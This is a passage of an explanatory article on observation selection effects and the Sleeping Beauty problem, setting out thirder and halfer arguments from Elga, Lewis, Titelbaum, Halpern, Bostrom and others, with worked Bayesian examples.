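# Observation selection effects and the Sleeping Beauty debate: what observers can infer from existing, and what follows about AI

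## What is an observation selection effect, and what is the Sleeping Beauty problem?

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because observers can gather evidence only where they are present. For example, anyone who considers the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are. The Sleeping Beauty problem is a probability puzzle about how to correct for such effects. Experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Philosophers who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Their disagreement affects several questions about artificial intelligence (AI), including how hard human-level AI is to build and what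 an AI system should believe about whether someone is testing it.

### Ordinary selection effects

Most selection effects have nothing to do with the observer's existence. The physicist Arthur Eddington gave a well-known example in 1939, reprinted by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews. A zoologist who studies fish casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. If the mesh is two inches wide, the catch doesn't support the first conclusion, because smaller creatures would slip through even if the sea were full of them. The conclusion about gills is better supported, because the mesh sorts creatures by size and not by how they breathe.

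Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, moves the example to a pond, where someone catches a hundred fish, all of them longer than six inches. How much that catch says about the smallest fish in the pond depends on the net, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. The rule concerns credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence someone has in a hypothesis H before seeing some evidence E is the prior, P(H). The probability that E would turn up if H were true is the likelihood, P(E | H). Updating means moving from the prior to a new credence, P(H | E), as follows:

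P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the sum, over all the rival hypotheses, of each one's prior multiplied by its likelihood.

Suppose that either every fish in a large pond is longer than six inches ("Big") or only half of them are ("Mixed"), and that each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. The first five fish caught are all longer than six inches. With a fine net that is equally likely to catch any fish, the likelihood of this catch is 1 under Big and (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, under Mixed. The new credence in Big is therefore (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/32), which is 32/33, or about 0.97. If a hundred fish were caught and all were longer than six inches, the likelihood under Mixed would be below one in 10³⁰, and Big would be practically certain.

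If the net's mesh is so wide that anything under six inches escapes, every fish in it will be long under either hypothesis. Both likelihoods are then 1, so the new credence in Big is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, unchanged. Catching a thousand more fish with the same net would not change it either.

Likelihoods are correct only if they account for how the evidence was obtained as well as what it was. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, observes that most philosophers accept some version of this demand, which they call the requirement of total evidence, but disagree about how to apply it. In practice, people often forget it. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by a wide margin, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken the addresses for its poll mainly from telephone books and car registries, and, as Bostrom notes,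 many of the poor voters who favoured Roosevelt had neither a telephone nor a car.

Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* describes how the statistician Abraham Wald advised the American military on where to armour its aircraft during the Second World War. Inspectors had counted the bullet holes on planes returning from combat. Wald recommended armouring the places where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not made it home to be inspected.

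### When the instrument is the observer

Wald was safe on the ground and knew that some planes were missing. A pilot who has only her own record to go on is in a worse position, because any pilot who can look back on her missions has survived all of them. Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for this second kind of bias, which arises because someone must be there to have the data.

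The evolution of intelligence is the standard example. Suppose that under "Easy", intelligent life evolves on every planet that has life, while under "Rare" it evolves on one such planet in a billion. Finding that it evolved on Earth doesn't favor Easy, because we could not have come into being on a planet without intelligent life. Under both hypotheses, every civilization that looks into its own origins finds that evolution produced it. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, as with the wide net, and the credences stay where they were. Someone who instead set the likelihoods at 1 and one in a billion, starting from even priors, would end up almost certain of Easy, but that calculation wrongly treats Earth as a planet drawn at random from all the living planets and then inspected. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) makes the same point with a far more extreme figure,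 one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Bostrom adds the condition that intelligent life must have been likely to evolve somewhere under both hypotheses. If the universe has a trillion planets with life, we would still expect about a thousand civilizations under Rare, so the condition is met. If it has only a thousand such planets, the chance of even one civilization under Rare is about one in a million. In that case, the fact that anyone exists is strong evidence against Rare.

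Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Bostrom imagines using telepathy to ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All would answer yes, and the surveyor would learn nothing without knowing how many species had replied or how many planets there were. Other questions would be more informative. For example, if every species reported an Earth-like home, that would be a reason to think that intelligence seldom evolves on other kinds of planet.

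Some philosophers reject the step that sets both likelihoods to 1. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White, whom Bostrom cites, take the evidence to be that intelligence evolved on *this* planet, not merely on whatever planet the observer turns out to occupy. That evidence is more probable under Easy and so supports it. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong way to understand the problem, and the net example suggests why: nobody could have singled out this planet beforehand and then checked what happened on it. The dispute remains open. Kotzen defends the dissenting side on a related question in cosmology, arguing that the apparent fine-tuning of the physical constants for life can be evidence even though observers could never have found constants that rule life out.

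According to *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, a web version of Bostrom's opening chapter, the cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" for reasoning about these effects in 1974. He later regretted the name because the subject concerns observers in general, not just human beings. Writers have since proposed more than thirty different "anthropic principles", some with little connection to selection effects.

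### Beliefs about where one is

The comparison of Easy with Rare leaves out the number of civilizations. In a universe with a trillion living planets, there are a trillion civilizations under Easy and about a thousand under Rare. Every civilization finds intelligence in its own past in either case, but under Easy there are a billion times as many civilizations to find it. It is not obvious whether someone who knows only that she belongs to one of them should count the larger number in favour of Easy.

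To answer, she has to reason about her own place among the civilizations as well as about what the universe contains. Philosophers call beliefs about who, where or when one is "self-locating" beliefs. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, contrasts them with beliefs about what the world is like. Someone unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02 may know the whole history of the world, including what happens at each of those minutes, and still not know which minute it is now. The philosopher David Lewis proposed representing this kind of uncertainty by spreading credence over "centred" possible worlds. A centred world is a possible world, meaning a complete way things might be, with one individual and one time marked, like a map with a "you are here" pin. Two centred worlds can therefore be the same possible world with a different individual or time marked.

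Uncertainty about what the world is like can be linked to uncertainty about where you are in it, as it is for the civilization wondering about Easy and Rare. The Sleeping Beauty problem is a simpler example of this link, with only one coin toss and two days.

### The experiment

On Sunday the experimenters explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. At each waking they ask for her credence that the coin landed heads, without telling her the day or the result. Then they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. On Wednesday they wake her and end the experiment.

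In Elga's version, the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to their state just before the experiment began, so a second waking feels exactly like a first. The drug does not have to exist, as long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described. Elga asks for her credence when she first wakes, but because she cannot tell a first waking from a second, the answer has to be the same for both.

| Coin | Monday | Tuesday |
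|---|---|---|
| Heads | Beauty wakes (H1) | Beauty sleeps |
| Tails | Beauty wakes (T1) | Beauty wakes (T2) |

On waking, Beauty is certain that she is in one of three situations, which Elga labels H1, T1 and T2. H1 is the only waking that follows heads, so her credence in heads must equal her credence that she is in H1. T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world, in which the coin lands tails and she is woken twice. They differ only in which of the two wakings she is now experiencing.

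The problem closely resembles the planet case. Beauty is certain to wake at least once however the coin lands, just as somebody was certain to find intelligence in their past under both Easy and Rare. The coin changes the number of wakings. The Tuesday after heads corresponds to a planet where intelligence never evolved, since nobody is awake then to notice anything. Everyone agrees that the prior is 1/2 and how many wakings follow each result, so any remaining disagreement must be about the reasoning. One difference is that the wakings all belong to one woman, whereas the civilizations consist of different beings, and some rules for counting observers treat the two cases differently.

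Elga opens with the simplest argument for each answer. Halfers argue that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because on Sunday she was sure the coin was fair and already knew she would wake, so she learns nothing new. Thirders consider many repetitions of the experiment. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so a thousand runs would produce about five hundred wakings after heads and a thousand after tails. Since about a third of all wakings follow heads, thirders conclude that her credence in heads on any one waking should be 1/3.

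Both sides accept each other's arithmetic. The same two proportions appear in an uncontroversial example from Sandberg, in which someone repeatedly picks at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. Half of the queues she joins are fast, but she spends only a third of her waiting time in fast ones. She can report both figures because they describe different things. Beauty has to give a single number without knowing what day it is, and the two sides disagree about which proportion, if either, should determine it.

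The gap between the two answers grows with the number of wakings. If tails brought N wakings instead of two, the thirder's reasoning would give heads a credence of 1/(N + 1), while the halfer's would leave it at 1/2. With a billion wakings, which matches the ratio between Easy and Rare, the thirder would be nearly certain of tails.

### Origin and reception

Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, devised the earliest examples of this kind in unpublished work of the mid-1980s. In his version, someone is woken every day for a long run of days after one result of the toss, and on a single random day of the run after the other. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, reached the problem by studying decision-makers who forget what they once knew. Elga reports that they gave a motivation for each of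 two answers and did not choose between them. In the same year Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry analysed a similar problem as a fair lottery, using a method that yields 1/3 when applied to Beauty. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who knew of Zuboff's examples, named the problem, and contributors to an internet puzzle forum were arguing over it by 1999. Elga's five-page paper, which defends 1/3, brought it to a wider philosophical audience in 2000. Lewis replied in 2001 in defence of 1/2, and by 2017 there were about a hundred articles on the problem.

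Philosophers disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked professional philosophers about it in a 2020 survey. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 27.74% of the 429 who responded to the question accepted or leaned toward one third, 18.65% toward one half, and 53.61% gave some other response. The answer options in the survey's planning document (PhilPapers 2020) allow for philosophers who are undecided, find the question unclear, or think there is no fact of the matter. Another 702 philosophers saw the question but skipped it or said they did not know the issue well enough. The percentages therefore describe only the 38% of philosophers who saw the question and responded, and the views of the rest may differ.

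## Why would the answer be one third?

When Beauty wakes, she could be in one of three situations: H1 (heads and Monday), T1 (tails and Monday) or T2 (tails and Tuesday). Elga argues that if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider T1 and T2 equally likely, and that if she learned instead that it was Monday, she should consider H1 and T1 equally likely. He concludes that all three are equally likely before she learns either fact, so her credence in each should be 1/3.

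### Elga's derivation

Suppose someone tells Beauty that the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2, two wakings that feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world. Elga concludes that she should give each a credence of 1/2. He relies on a principle of indifference, a rule that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal credence. He needs only a very restricted form of it, for situations that feel the same and differ only in the person's location within one world.

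In the actual experiment nobody has told Beauty how the coin landed, so the argument needs a further premise to get back to her real situation. Elga assumes that the credence she would have after learning something equals the credence she has now, conditional on it. This gives:

P(T1 | T1 or T2) = 1/2, and so P(T1) = P(T2)

Now suppose someone tells her that it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. The experimenters always wake her on Monday, so they have no need to toss the coin on Sunday. They could toss it on Monday night, just in time to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. If they did, and Beauty knew that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. That should be 1/2. By the same assumption about learning:

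P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and so P(H1) = P(T1)

This step also assumes that the timing of the toss makes no difference to what Beauty should believe. It relies, too, on a rule that David Lewis named the Principal Principle: someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no evidence about how it turned out, should set her credence equal to that chance. All three credences are now equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

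The three wakings come out equally likely partly because the coin is fair, not merely because there are three of them. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Beauty, shows this with a biased coin. If the chance of heads is 1/4, the Monday step makes T1 three times as likely as H1. T2 is as likely as T1, so the credence in heads is 1/7. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, compares thirders to the mathematician d'Alembert, who put the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses at 2/3 instead of 3/4. D'Alembert reasoned that the game ends if the first toss is heads, so he listed three outcomes (heads, tails then heads, tails then tails) and gave each 1/3. The comparison seems unfair to Elga, who gets the equality of H1 and T1 from the chance of the coin rather than by counting outcomes.

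Critics have mostly attacked the Monday step. Zhang, following Marc Burock, objects that moving the toss to Monday night gives Beauty extra information, because when she learns that it is Monday she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet. In the original experiment the coin has already landed, and Zhang calculates that learning it is Monday should then raise her credence in heads to 2/3. But the calculation assumes that her credence in heads on waking is 1/2, which thirders deny. Halpern (2018) works through the same calculation in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* and notes that it therefore cannot establish 1/2. Burock's point about timing does not depend on the calculation, but it awkwardly implies that Beauty, knowing that it is Monday, should be more confident of heads if the coin already lies hidden under a cup than if the experimenters are about to toss it. Lewis, in his reply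 to Elga, instead denied that the Principal Principle applies on Monday.

Halpern accepts that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday. But he rejects Elga's assumption that, before she learns the day, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday must also be 1/2. A credence conditional on something can differ from the credence one would have after learning it. For example, a man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is may be sure that, if she were unfaithful, he would never find out. Yet if he learned that she was unfaithful, he would be certain that he had found out. Halpern describes a version of the experiment in which Beauty sometimes learns the day. She can consistently have a credence of 1/2 in heads when she learns that it is Monday, while her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3 when she wakes and learns nothing.

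### Counting wakings or counting tosses

The frequency argument replaces these premises with a different one. Over many repetitions, about a third of all wakings follow heads. To turn that proportion into a credence, Beauty has to treat her present waking as a typical member of the whole series, even if the experiment happens only once.

Zhang objects that this confuses how much an outcome yields with how probable it is. In a game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a hundred tosses of a fair coin would pay about 150. A third of that would come from heads, but nobody would conclude that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Zhang thinks wakings are like the winnings, so we should divide by the number of experiments to get the probability of heads.

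*The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (Groisman, 2008) treats the two proportions as answers to different questions. In Groisman's example, which Zhang recounts, an experimenter puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of adding a green ball, but a ball later drawn from the full box has a 1/3 chance of being green. Groisman thinks that waking up is like drawing a ball, so Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes, and that this does not conflict with her Sunday credence of 1/2. Zhang thinks that the question Beauty is asked corresponds to putting a ball in the box.

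The comparison with winnings leaves out Beauty's uncertainty about which of the possible wakings she is having. A player who is paid 2 for tails knows what she has received. Beauty's uncertainty makes drawing a ball look like a fair model of her position. But the frequencies don't prove that the model is fair, since someone who rejects it can accept every count of wakings and still answer 1/2.

### Titelbaum's argument

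Halpern, crediting the philosopher Alan Hájek, observes that Elga's argument depends less on indifference than it seems to. Once H1 and T1 have equal credence, heads can have a credence of 1/2 only if T2 has zero credence, and Beauty clearly can't rule out Tuesday. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) shows that Beauty's credence in heads should be lower when she wakes on Monday than it was on Sunday night, and his argument uses neither indifference nor the Principal Principle.

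Titelbaum adds one detail to the experiment. Before each waking ends, the experimenters tell Beauty what day it is, and she knows on Sunday that they will. He then compares her credence in heads at three times.

Between Monday morning and Monday night she learns that it is Monday. In the morning she still thought it might be Tuesday, and on Tuesday the coin must have landed tails. Removing that possibility raises her credence in heads:

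P(heads, Monday night) = P(heads, Monday morning) / P(it is Monday, Monday morning)

The number she divides by is less than 1, so her credence in heads is higher at night than in the morning.

The other comparison is between Sunday night and Monday night. At both times Beauty knows what day it is, so she can restate any belief about "today" using the name of the day. When her beliefs are stated this way, she has learned nothing about the world between the two nights, so her credence in heads should be the same on both. Since her credence should be lower on Monday morning than on Monday night, it should also be lower on Monday morning than on Sunday night. To conclude that it should be below 1/2, the argument does rely on the Principal Principle, but only to set her Sunday credence at 1/2, which nobody disputes.

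A halfer has to reject one of these comparisons. Lewis accepted that Beauty's credence in heads rises during Monday but thought it ended above its Sunday level. Nick Bostrom kept it at 1/2 throughout. He argued in 2007 that by Monday night Beauty has learned both that it is Monday and that someone told her so. Titelbaum replies that she was always certain someone would tell her the day, so she learns from the extra fact only that some time has passed.

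Titelbaum gets the exact value of 1/3 from another version, which he calls Technicolor Beauty. While the experimenters toss the coin, a friend of Beauty's rolls a fair die in another room. If the result is odd, he leaves a red piece of paper where she will see it on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he leaves blue on Monday and red on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, and when she wakes she sees the red paper.

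The colour gives her a way to pick out the present day without the word "today". She is awake on the red-paper day, and on Sunday she wasn't certain that she would be. After tails she wakes on both days, so she is certain to wake on the red one. After heads she wakes only on Monday, which is the red day with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(heads | awake on the red day) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

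All the probabilities on the right are ones Beauty holds on Sunday, when everyone agrees about them. The colour matters only because it differs between the two days. If the paper were red on both, she would have been certain from the start that she would see red, and the calculation would leave the probability of heads at 1/2.

One objection is that the coloured paper changes the problem, so that 1/3 is right for Technicolor Beauty but wrong for the original. Titelbaum answers by considering the moment after Beauty wakes and before she looks at the paper. She knows that she is about to see either red or blue and that, by the same calculation, her credence in heads will be 1/3 in either case, so it should already be 1/3. But at that moment she knows nothing about the coin that the original Beauty doesn't know, so the answer should be the same for both. Zhang rejects the argument because it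 treats overlapping events as mutually exclusive. Beauty does wake on both the red day and the blue day after tails, but she sees only one colour at each waking, and Titelbaum's argument concerns what she sees at the current one.

### What Beauty learns by waking

The commonest objection to 1/3 is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, and so has no reason to change her mind when she does. Elga agrees that she gets no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out a possible world. He thinks her credence should change anyway, because her location in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday her credence in heads was 1/2 whatever time she supposed it to be. When she wakes, it is 1/2 on the assumption that it is Monday and 0 on the assumption that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is:

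P(heads) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

This shows how a thirder's credences fit together, but it would not persuade a halfer. Zhang computes the same average with a halfer's numbers, 3/4 for Monday and 2/3 for heads given Monday, and gets 1/2.

Other thirders maintain that Beauty does learn something when she wakes. Groisman lists Cian Dorr, Frank Arntzenius, Ruth Weintraub and Terence Horgan among them. Walleghem identifies the new evidence as "I am awake now", a self-locating belief that differs from "I wake at least once", which was certain on Sunday. Suppose that each waking lasts eight hours. During the 48 hours of the experiment, Beauty is awake for eight hours after heads and sixteen after tails, so the probability that she is awake at a given moment is 1/6 after heads and 1/3 after tails. By Bayes' rule, being awake lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Any other length of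 waking would give the same result, because the length cancels out.

To show that this evidence is real, Walleghem introduces an outside visitor, Prince Probability, who first appeared in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024), the paper behind the thesis chapter. The Prince knows how the experiment works but not what day it is, and he can open the door of Beauty's sealed laboratory whenever he likes. Before he opens it, his credence in heads is 1/2. If he finds her awake, he lowers it to 1/3, because she spends more time awake after tails. If he finds her asleep, he raises it, and here the amount depends on how long the wakings last. His credence rises to about 0.93 if each lasts 23 hours, but only to 0.505 if each lasts one hour. Radford Neal, Robert Stalnaker and Horgan had earlier imagined a second participant whom the experimenters wake on both days. The Prince, however, never sleeps and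 takes no part in the experiment.

People disagree about whether Beauty can use the Prince's reasoning, though nobody disputes that it works for him. A halfer can point out that the Prince might have found her asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep. This is like the fishing example, with the Prince using the fine net and Beauty the wide one. Walleghem replies that Beauty learns nothing about the coin from the Prince's visit, so if they should agree on 1/3 once they meet, she should have held 1/3 before he came in.

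A halfer could say that the Prince's visit is evidence for tails. Suppose he comes on one of the two days, chosen at random. He is certain to find her awake after tails, but has only an even chance after heads. The same reasoning applies, however, to a waking without him, which is also certain after tails and has an even chance after heads. Her credence in heads would therefore fall to 1/3 whether he came or not, just as it does for either colour of paper.

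### The Reflection Principle

Another objection uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which links present credences to future ones. In the weak form that Elga discusses, if someone is certain that she will have a particular credence tomorrow, and that she will neither receive new information nor suffer any lapse of reasoning or memory before then, she should have that credence now. On Sunday, a thirder is certain that her credence in heads on Monday will be 1/3. She expects no new information in Elga's sense, and the experimenters won't give her the drug until after she has woken. The principle therefore requires her credence in heads to be 1/3 on Sunday, even though the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet.

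Elga, who credits the point to Ned Hall, accepts the conflict and concludes that the Reflection Principle is false. He thinks the principle does not account for cases where a person's location in time becomes relevant to a question even though she has learned nothing about the world and made no mistake.

Halpern uses a model that he and Mark Tuttle developed for computing systems to look for the source of the conflict. A "run" is one complete history of the system, and a "point" is one moment in a run. Beauty's experiment has two runs, heads and tails, each with a probability of 1/2. When she wakes, she can't tell three points apart, one on the heads run and two on the tails run. The model can turn the probabilities of runs into credences about points in two ways.

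| Method | H1 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each run's probability among its points | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Give every point its run's full probability, then rescale so that the total is 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Halpern calls a system synchronous if the people in it always know what time it is. Each run of such a system contains at most one of the points that a person can't tell apart, so the two methods can disagree only in asynchronous systems such as Beauty's. The drug isn't essential, because someone who forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing could face the same three points. Titelbaum similarly replaces the second waking with a perfect copy of Beauty, who wakes at the same time in an identical room. Beauty is then unsure who she is instead of what day it is, but the problem has the same structure.

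For people who forget nothing, Halpern proves that dividing each run's probability among its points preserves two familiar principles, even in asynchronous systems. Credences about which run is actual change only by conditioning on evidence, and a present credence always lies between the lowest and highest credences the person might have at a given later time. Giving every point its run's full probability breaks both principles. Under that method, Beauty's credence in heads goes from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens. Halpern counts this in favour of dividing, and so of 1/2, although he thinks arguments from frequencies and betting can support either method.

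How much this should count against thirders depends on how far one trusts the Reflection Principle when people don't know the time. Halpern discusses an example, due to John Collins, in which the principle gives odd results unrelated to the choice between the two methods. A prisoner has two clocks, one reading 6 p.m. and the other 7 p.m., and he knows that one of them is right but not which. His jailer has tossed a fair coin and will turn off the lights at midnight if it landed heads. Suppose it is now half past eleven and the lights are still on. If the slower clock is right, the faster one reads 12:30, so the prisoner can rule out the possibility that the coin landed heads and the faster clock is right, since the lights would already be off. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and only one includes heads, so his credence in heads is 1/3. If the faster clock is right, neither clock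 has reached midnight and his credence is still 1/2. At the start of the evening, he can therefore expect his credence at half past eleven to be either 1/3 or 1/2, with an average of 5/12, yet his credence at the start is 1/2 and he has no reason to change it.

Both methods give these numbers. They satisfy Halpern's version of Reflection, since 1/2 is one of the two possible later credences, but violate the stricter and more natural requirement that a present credence equal the average of the later ones. Halpern says our intuitions here come from synchronous cases and mislead us in others. Thirders can use this point to defend their view, but Beauty's case is worse for them than the prisoner's, because all her later credences are below 1/2.

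Dividing each run's probability has its own problem, as Titelbaum points out. It gives 1/2 for the original Beauty and 1/3 for Technicolor Beauty. Like the coloured paper, any detail that might not occur at her other waking, such as a cough or a fly buzzing into the room, pushes her credence in heads below 1/2. Suppose each waking has a one in a hundred chance of a fly, independently of the others. The probability of at least one fly during the experiment is then 0.01 after heads and 0.0199 after tails. On seeing a fly, Beauty would lower her credence in heads to 0.01/0.0299, or about 0.334. Real wakings are full of such details, so someone who follows this method will almost never stay at exactly 1/2.

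### A million wakings

If tails leads to N wakings, Elga's derivation gives the thirder a credence of 1/(N + 1) in heads. The indifference step makes the N tails situations equally likely, and the Monday step makes H1 as likely as the first of them. All N + 1 situations are therefore equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

Walleghem derives the same formula from "I am awake now" and also gives a version for a biased coin. If the chance of heads is h, the credence in heads on waking is h / (h + N(1 − h)).

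Halpern gives an example that shows why some people distrust the result. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, in which case Beauty wakes once, and a 1% chance of landing tails, in which case she wakes 9,900 times. On Sunday she is almost certain of heads. She knows that she will wake either way and that nothing she sees on waking will depend on the coin. Yet under the formula, her credence in heads when she wakes is about 1%. With a fair coin and a million wakings after tails, it would be about one in a million.

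The experimenter could therefore make Beauty confident of almost anything by attaching enough wakings to it. Even if tails had only a one-in-a-million chance, she would favour it by about a thousand to one if it led to a billion wakings. The Self-Indication Assumption, which applies the thirder's reasoning to numbers of observers, has the same consequence.

Thirders can answer that these credences match the frequencies. In a long series of experiments with a fair coin and a million wakings after tails, only about one waking in a million would follow heads, so a Beauty who was always confident of tails would be right at almost every waking. A visitor who chose one of the million days at random and found her awake should be equally confident, because after heads she would have been asleep on all but one of them. Her conclusion seems strange and his doesn't because he could easily have found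 her asleep, while she could never have found herself asleep.

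## Why would the answer be one half?

In his 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis defended 1/2 on the principle that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. When Beauty wakes, she learns that she is in H1, T1 or T2. Lewis thought this was irrelevant to how the coin landed, since she was going to wake either way. He concluded that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, as it was on Sunday.

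Zhang states the argument with Bayes' rule. The probability that Beauty wakes at some point is 1 if the coin lands heads and 1 overall, so:

P(heads | she wakes) = (1/2 × 1) / 1 = 1/2

As with the wide fishing net, the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Thirders who think Beauty learns "I am awake now" would say the formula leaves out part of her evidence.

### Two thirds on Monday

Lewis agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 are equally likely. If heads has a credence of 1/2, then H1 gets 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. Now suppose someone tells Beauty that it is Monday, which rules out T2:

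P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

In *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, Cozic shows how little Elga and Lewis disagree about. Both start from a credence of 1/2 in heads on Sunday, give T1 and T2 equal credence, and have Beauty condition on what she learns. Both also think that her credence in heads rises by 1/6 when she learns that it is Monday. They differ over when 1/2 seems to be the right answer. Elga starts with 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday and works back to 1/3 on waking, while Lewis starts with 1/2 on waking and works forward to 2/3.

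Lewis also agreed that it makes no difference whether the experimenters toss the coin on Sunday or on Monday night. Beauty could therefore know that it is Monday, see an experimenter about to toss a fair coin, and be twice as confident of heads as of tails. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and it becomes harder to accept as the number of wakings after tails increases. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom 2007) describes a case in which tails leads to a million further days of waking instead of one. On learning that it is Monday, a follower of Lewis would have a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,002 in heads.

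Bostrom also turns this into a bet. On Monday, the experimenters offer Beauty $1,000 if the next ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads, but she must pay $100,000 if any lands tails. If any does, they will also keep waking her for about a million days, erasing her memory each time. They offer the bet only on Monday, so she can infer the day from the offer. The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024, but by Lewis's reasoning, learning that it is Monday favours ten heads by about a million to one, because if any toss landed tails, almost all her wakings would come later. Her credence in ten heads would then be above 99%, and the bet would look good to her, but Bostrom thinks she would be crazy to take it.

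Lewis's defence was that Beauty's evidence falls under an exception to his Principal Principle. The exception covers evidence that reveals something about the outcome by another route, such as a message from an oracle. Lewis counted "it is Monday" as evidence of this kind because it tells Beauty that she is not in the future. Bostrom notes that this fits Lewis's theory of chance. In that theory, chances summarise patterns of events in the world, not facts about where anyone is, so knowing the chance need not make those facts irrelevant.

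Bostrom points out that the same defence weakens the argument for 1/2. If learning that she is not in the future can affect Beauty's credence in heads, then so might learning, when she wakes, that it is no longer Sunday and she is somewhere in the experiment. Lewis gave no reason for treating only the first piece of information as relevant.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that Lewis's view conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which halfers often cite against thirders. If Beauty expects someone to tell her on Monday what day it is, she is certain on Sunday that her credence in heads will then become 2/3. Losing track of time cannot excuse the change, because by then she knows what day it is.

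### Keeping one half throughout

Double halfers avoid this result by keeping Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday.

| Position | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, lists Bostrom, Rachael Briggs, Christopher Meacham and Joel Pust as double halfers, and reports that most published positions are thirder. Double halfers have to explain why Beauty shouldn't condition on its being Monday when she learns that it is, since doing so would raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

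Bostrom's explanation, which he calls the hybrid model, divides Beauty's life into short stretches according to what she knows. Monday contains a stretch before anyone tells her the day and a stretch after. When she hears that it is Monday, she learns that she is in an informed Monday stretch, not an uninformed one. A moment earlier she was certain that she was not in an informed stretch, so her credence in heads conditional on being in one was undefined. Bostrom concludes that she had no earlier conditional credence to follow and can set her credence in heads at 1/2 without breaking the rule of conditioning.

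The same reasoning could excuse people from conditioning altogether, because anyone who learns anything moves from an uninformed stretch to an informed one. Bostrom replies that this move is usually irrelevant to the question and can be ignored, but that Beauty's case is an exception. His main reason is that the alternatives are worse. Lewis's view leads to taking the bet on ten heads, and the thirder's view leads to favouring hypotheses merely because they contain more wakings. These are reasons to want an exception, but they do not provide a general test for when one applies. Bostrom calls his defence tentative.

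The hybrid model does have an answer to the argument from frequencies. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment in two successive weeks without knowing which week it is. Two heads would give her two wakings, both after heads. One head and one tail would give her three wakings, one of them after heads, and two tails would give her four, none after heads. Bostrom divides the probability of each sequence equally among its wakings:

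P(heads this week) = 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12

With more weeks the answer approaches 1/3, because it becomes nearly certain that about a third of her actual wakings follow heads. In a single experiment, either all of her wakings follow heads or none do, and the 1/3 comes from counting wakings that never happen. This explains why 1/3 seems right for a long series and 1/2 for a single run. It also means Beauty's credence about this week's coin depends on how many other weeks she spends in the laboratory.

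Cozic replaces conditioning with imaging, a rule Lewis had introduced for a different purpose. Conditioning removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the credences of the rest in proportion. Imaging moves the credence of each excluded possibility to the most similar one that remains. Cozic treats T1 as most similar to T2, since the coin lands tails in both. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, T2's credence of 1/4 goes to T1, so T1 rises to 1/2 and H1 stays at 1/2.

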